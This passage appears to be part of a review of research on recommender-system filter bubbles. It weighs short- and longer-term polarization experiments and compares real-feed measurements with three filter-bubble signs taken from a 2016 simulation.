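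In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They used a site that imitated YouTube, slanted its recommendations to produce filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", and found little effect on opinions. Two of the researchers, Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, had also worked on the 2018 simulation of retrained recommenders.

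This counts against any model in which a few slanted recommendations are enough to polarise people. It is only weak evidence against models in which small shifts add up over hundreds of rounds, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers also set the slant themselves, so the experiments can't show whether a recommender would have produced it.

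Longer experiments are possible, but many participants drop out. Budak, Kamin and Rutherford (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and test five algorithms meant to reduce polarisation. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. The control group saw the platforms' usual ranking, so the experiment compares one filter with another and has no unfiltered feed.

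### The 2016 signs in real feeds

The shares of on-topic content measured on TikTok and Weibo are close equivalents of core share, one of Gottron and Schwagereit's three signs of a filter bubble. The other two signs have no close equivalent in these studies. Each on-topic share covers a single topic that the researchers chose, whereas an agent's core interest comes from its whole profile.

None of the studies reports active contacts, the fraction of a user's friends whose posts still reach the user. Min and colleagues counted how many of the accounts a bot followed were on its topic, and Gauthier and colleagues recorded which kinds of account people followed. Neither figure shows how many of those accounts had dropped out of the feed.

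Active vocabulary, the fraction of all words that a user still sees, has no direct equivalent either. Min and colleagues came nearest when they counted words in the on-topic messages. The most common word, often a celebrity's name, appeared in up to 40% of the entertainment bots' messages on average, and in no more than 15% of the science bots'. This measures how much a few words dominate a topic, not how many words have disappeared. They also compared the two topics with each other instead of with the random bots.

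The 2016 simulation's most distinctive results are still untested on a real platform. None of these studies compared a filter that selects by author with one that selects by words, or checked whether people with the most friends lose the largest share of those friends.
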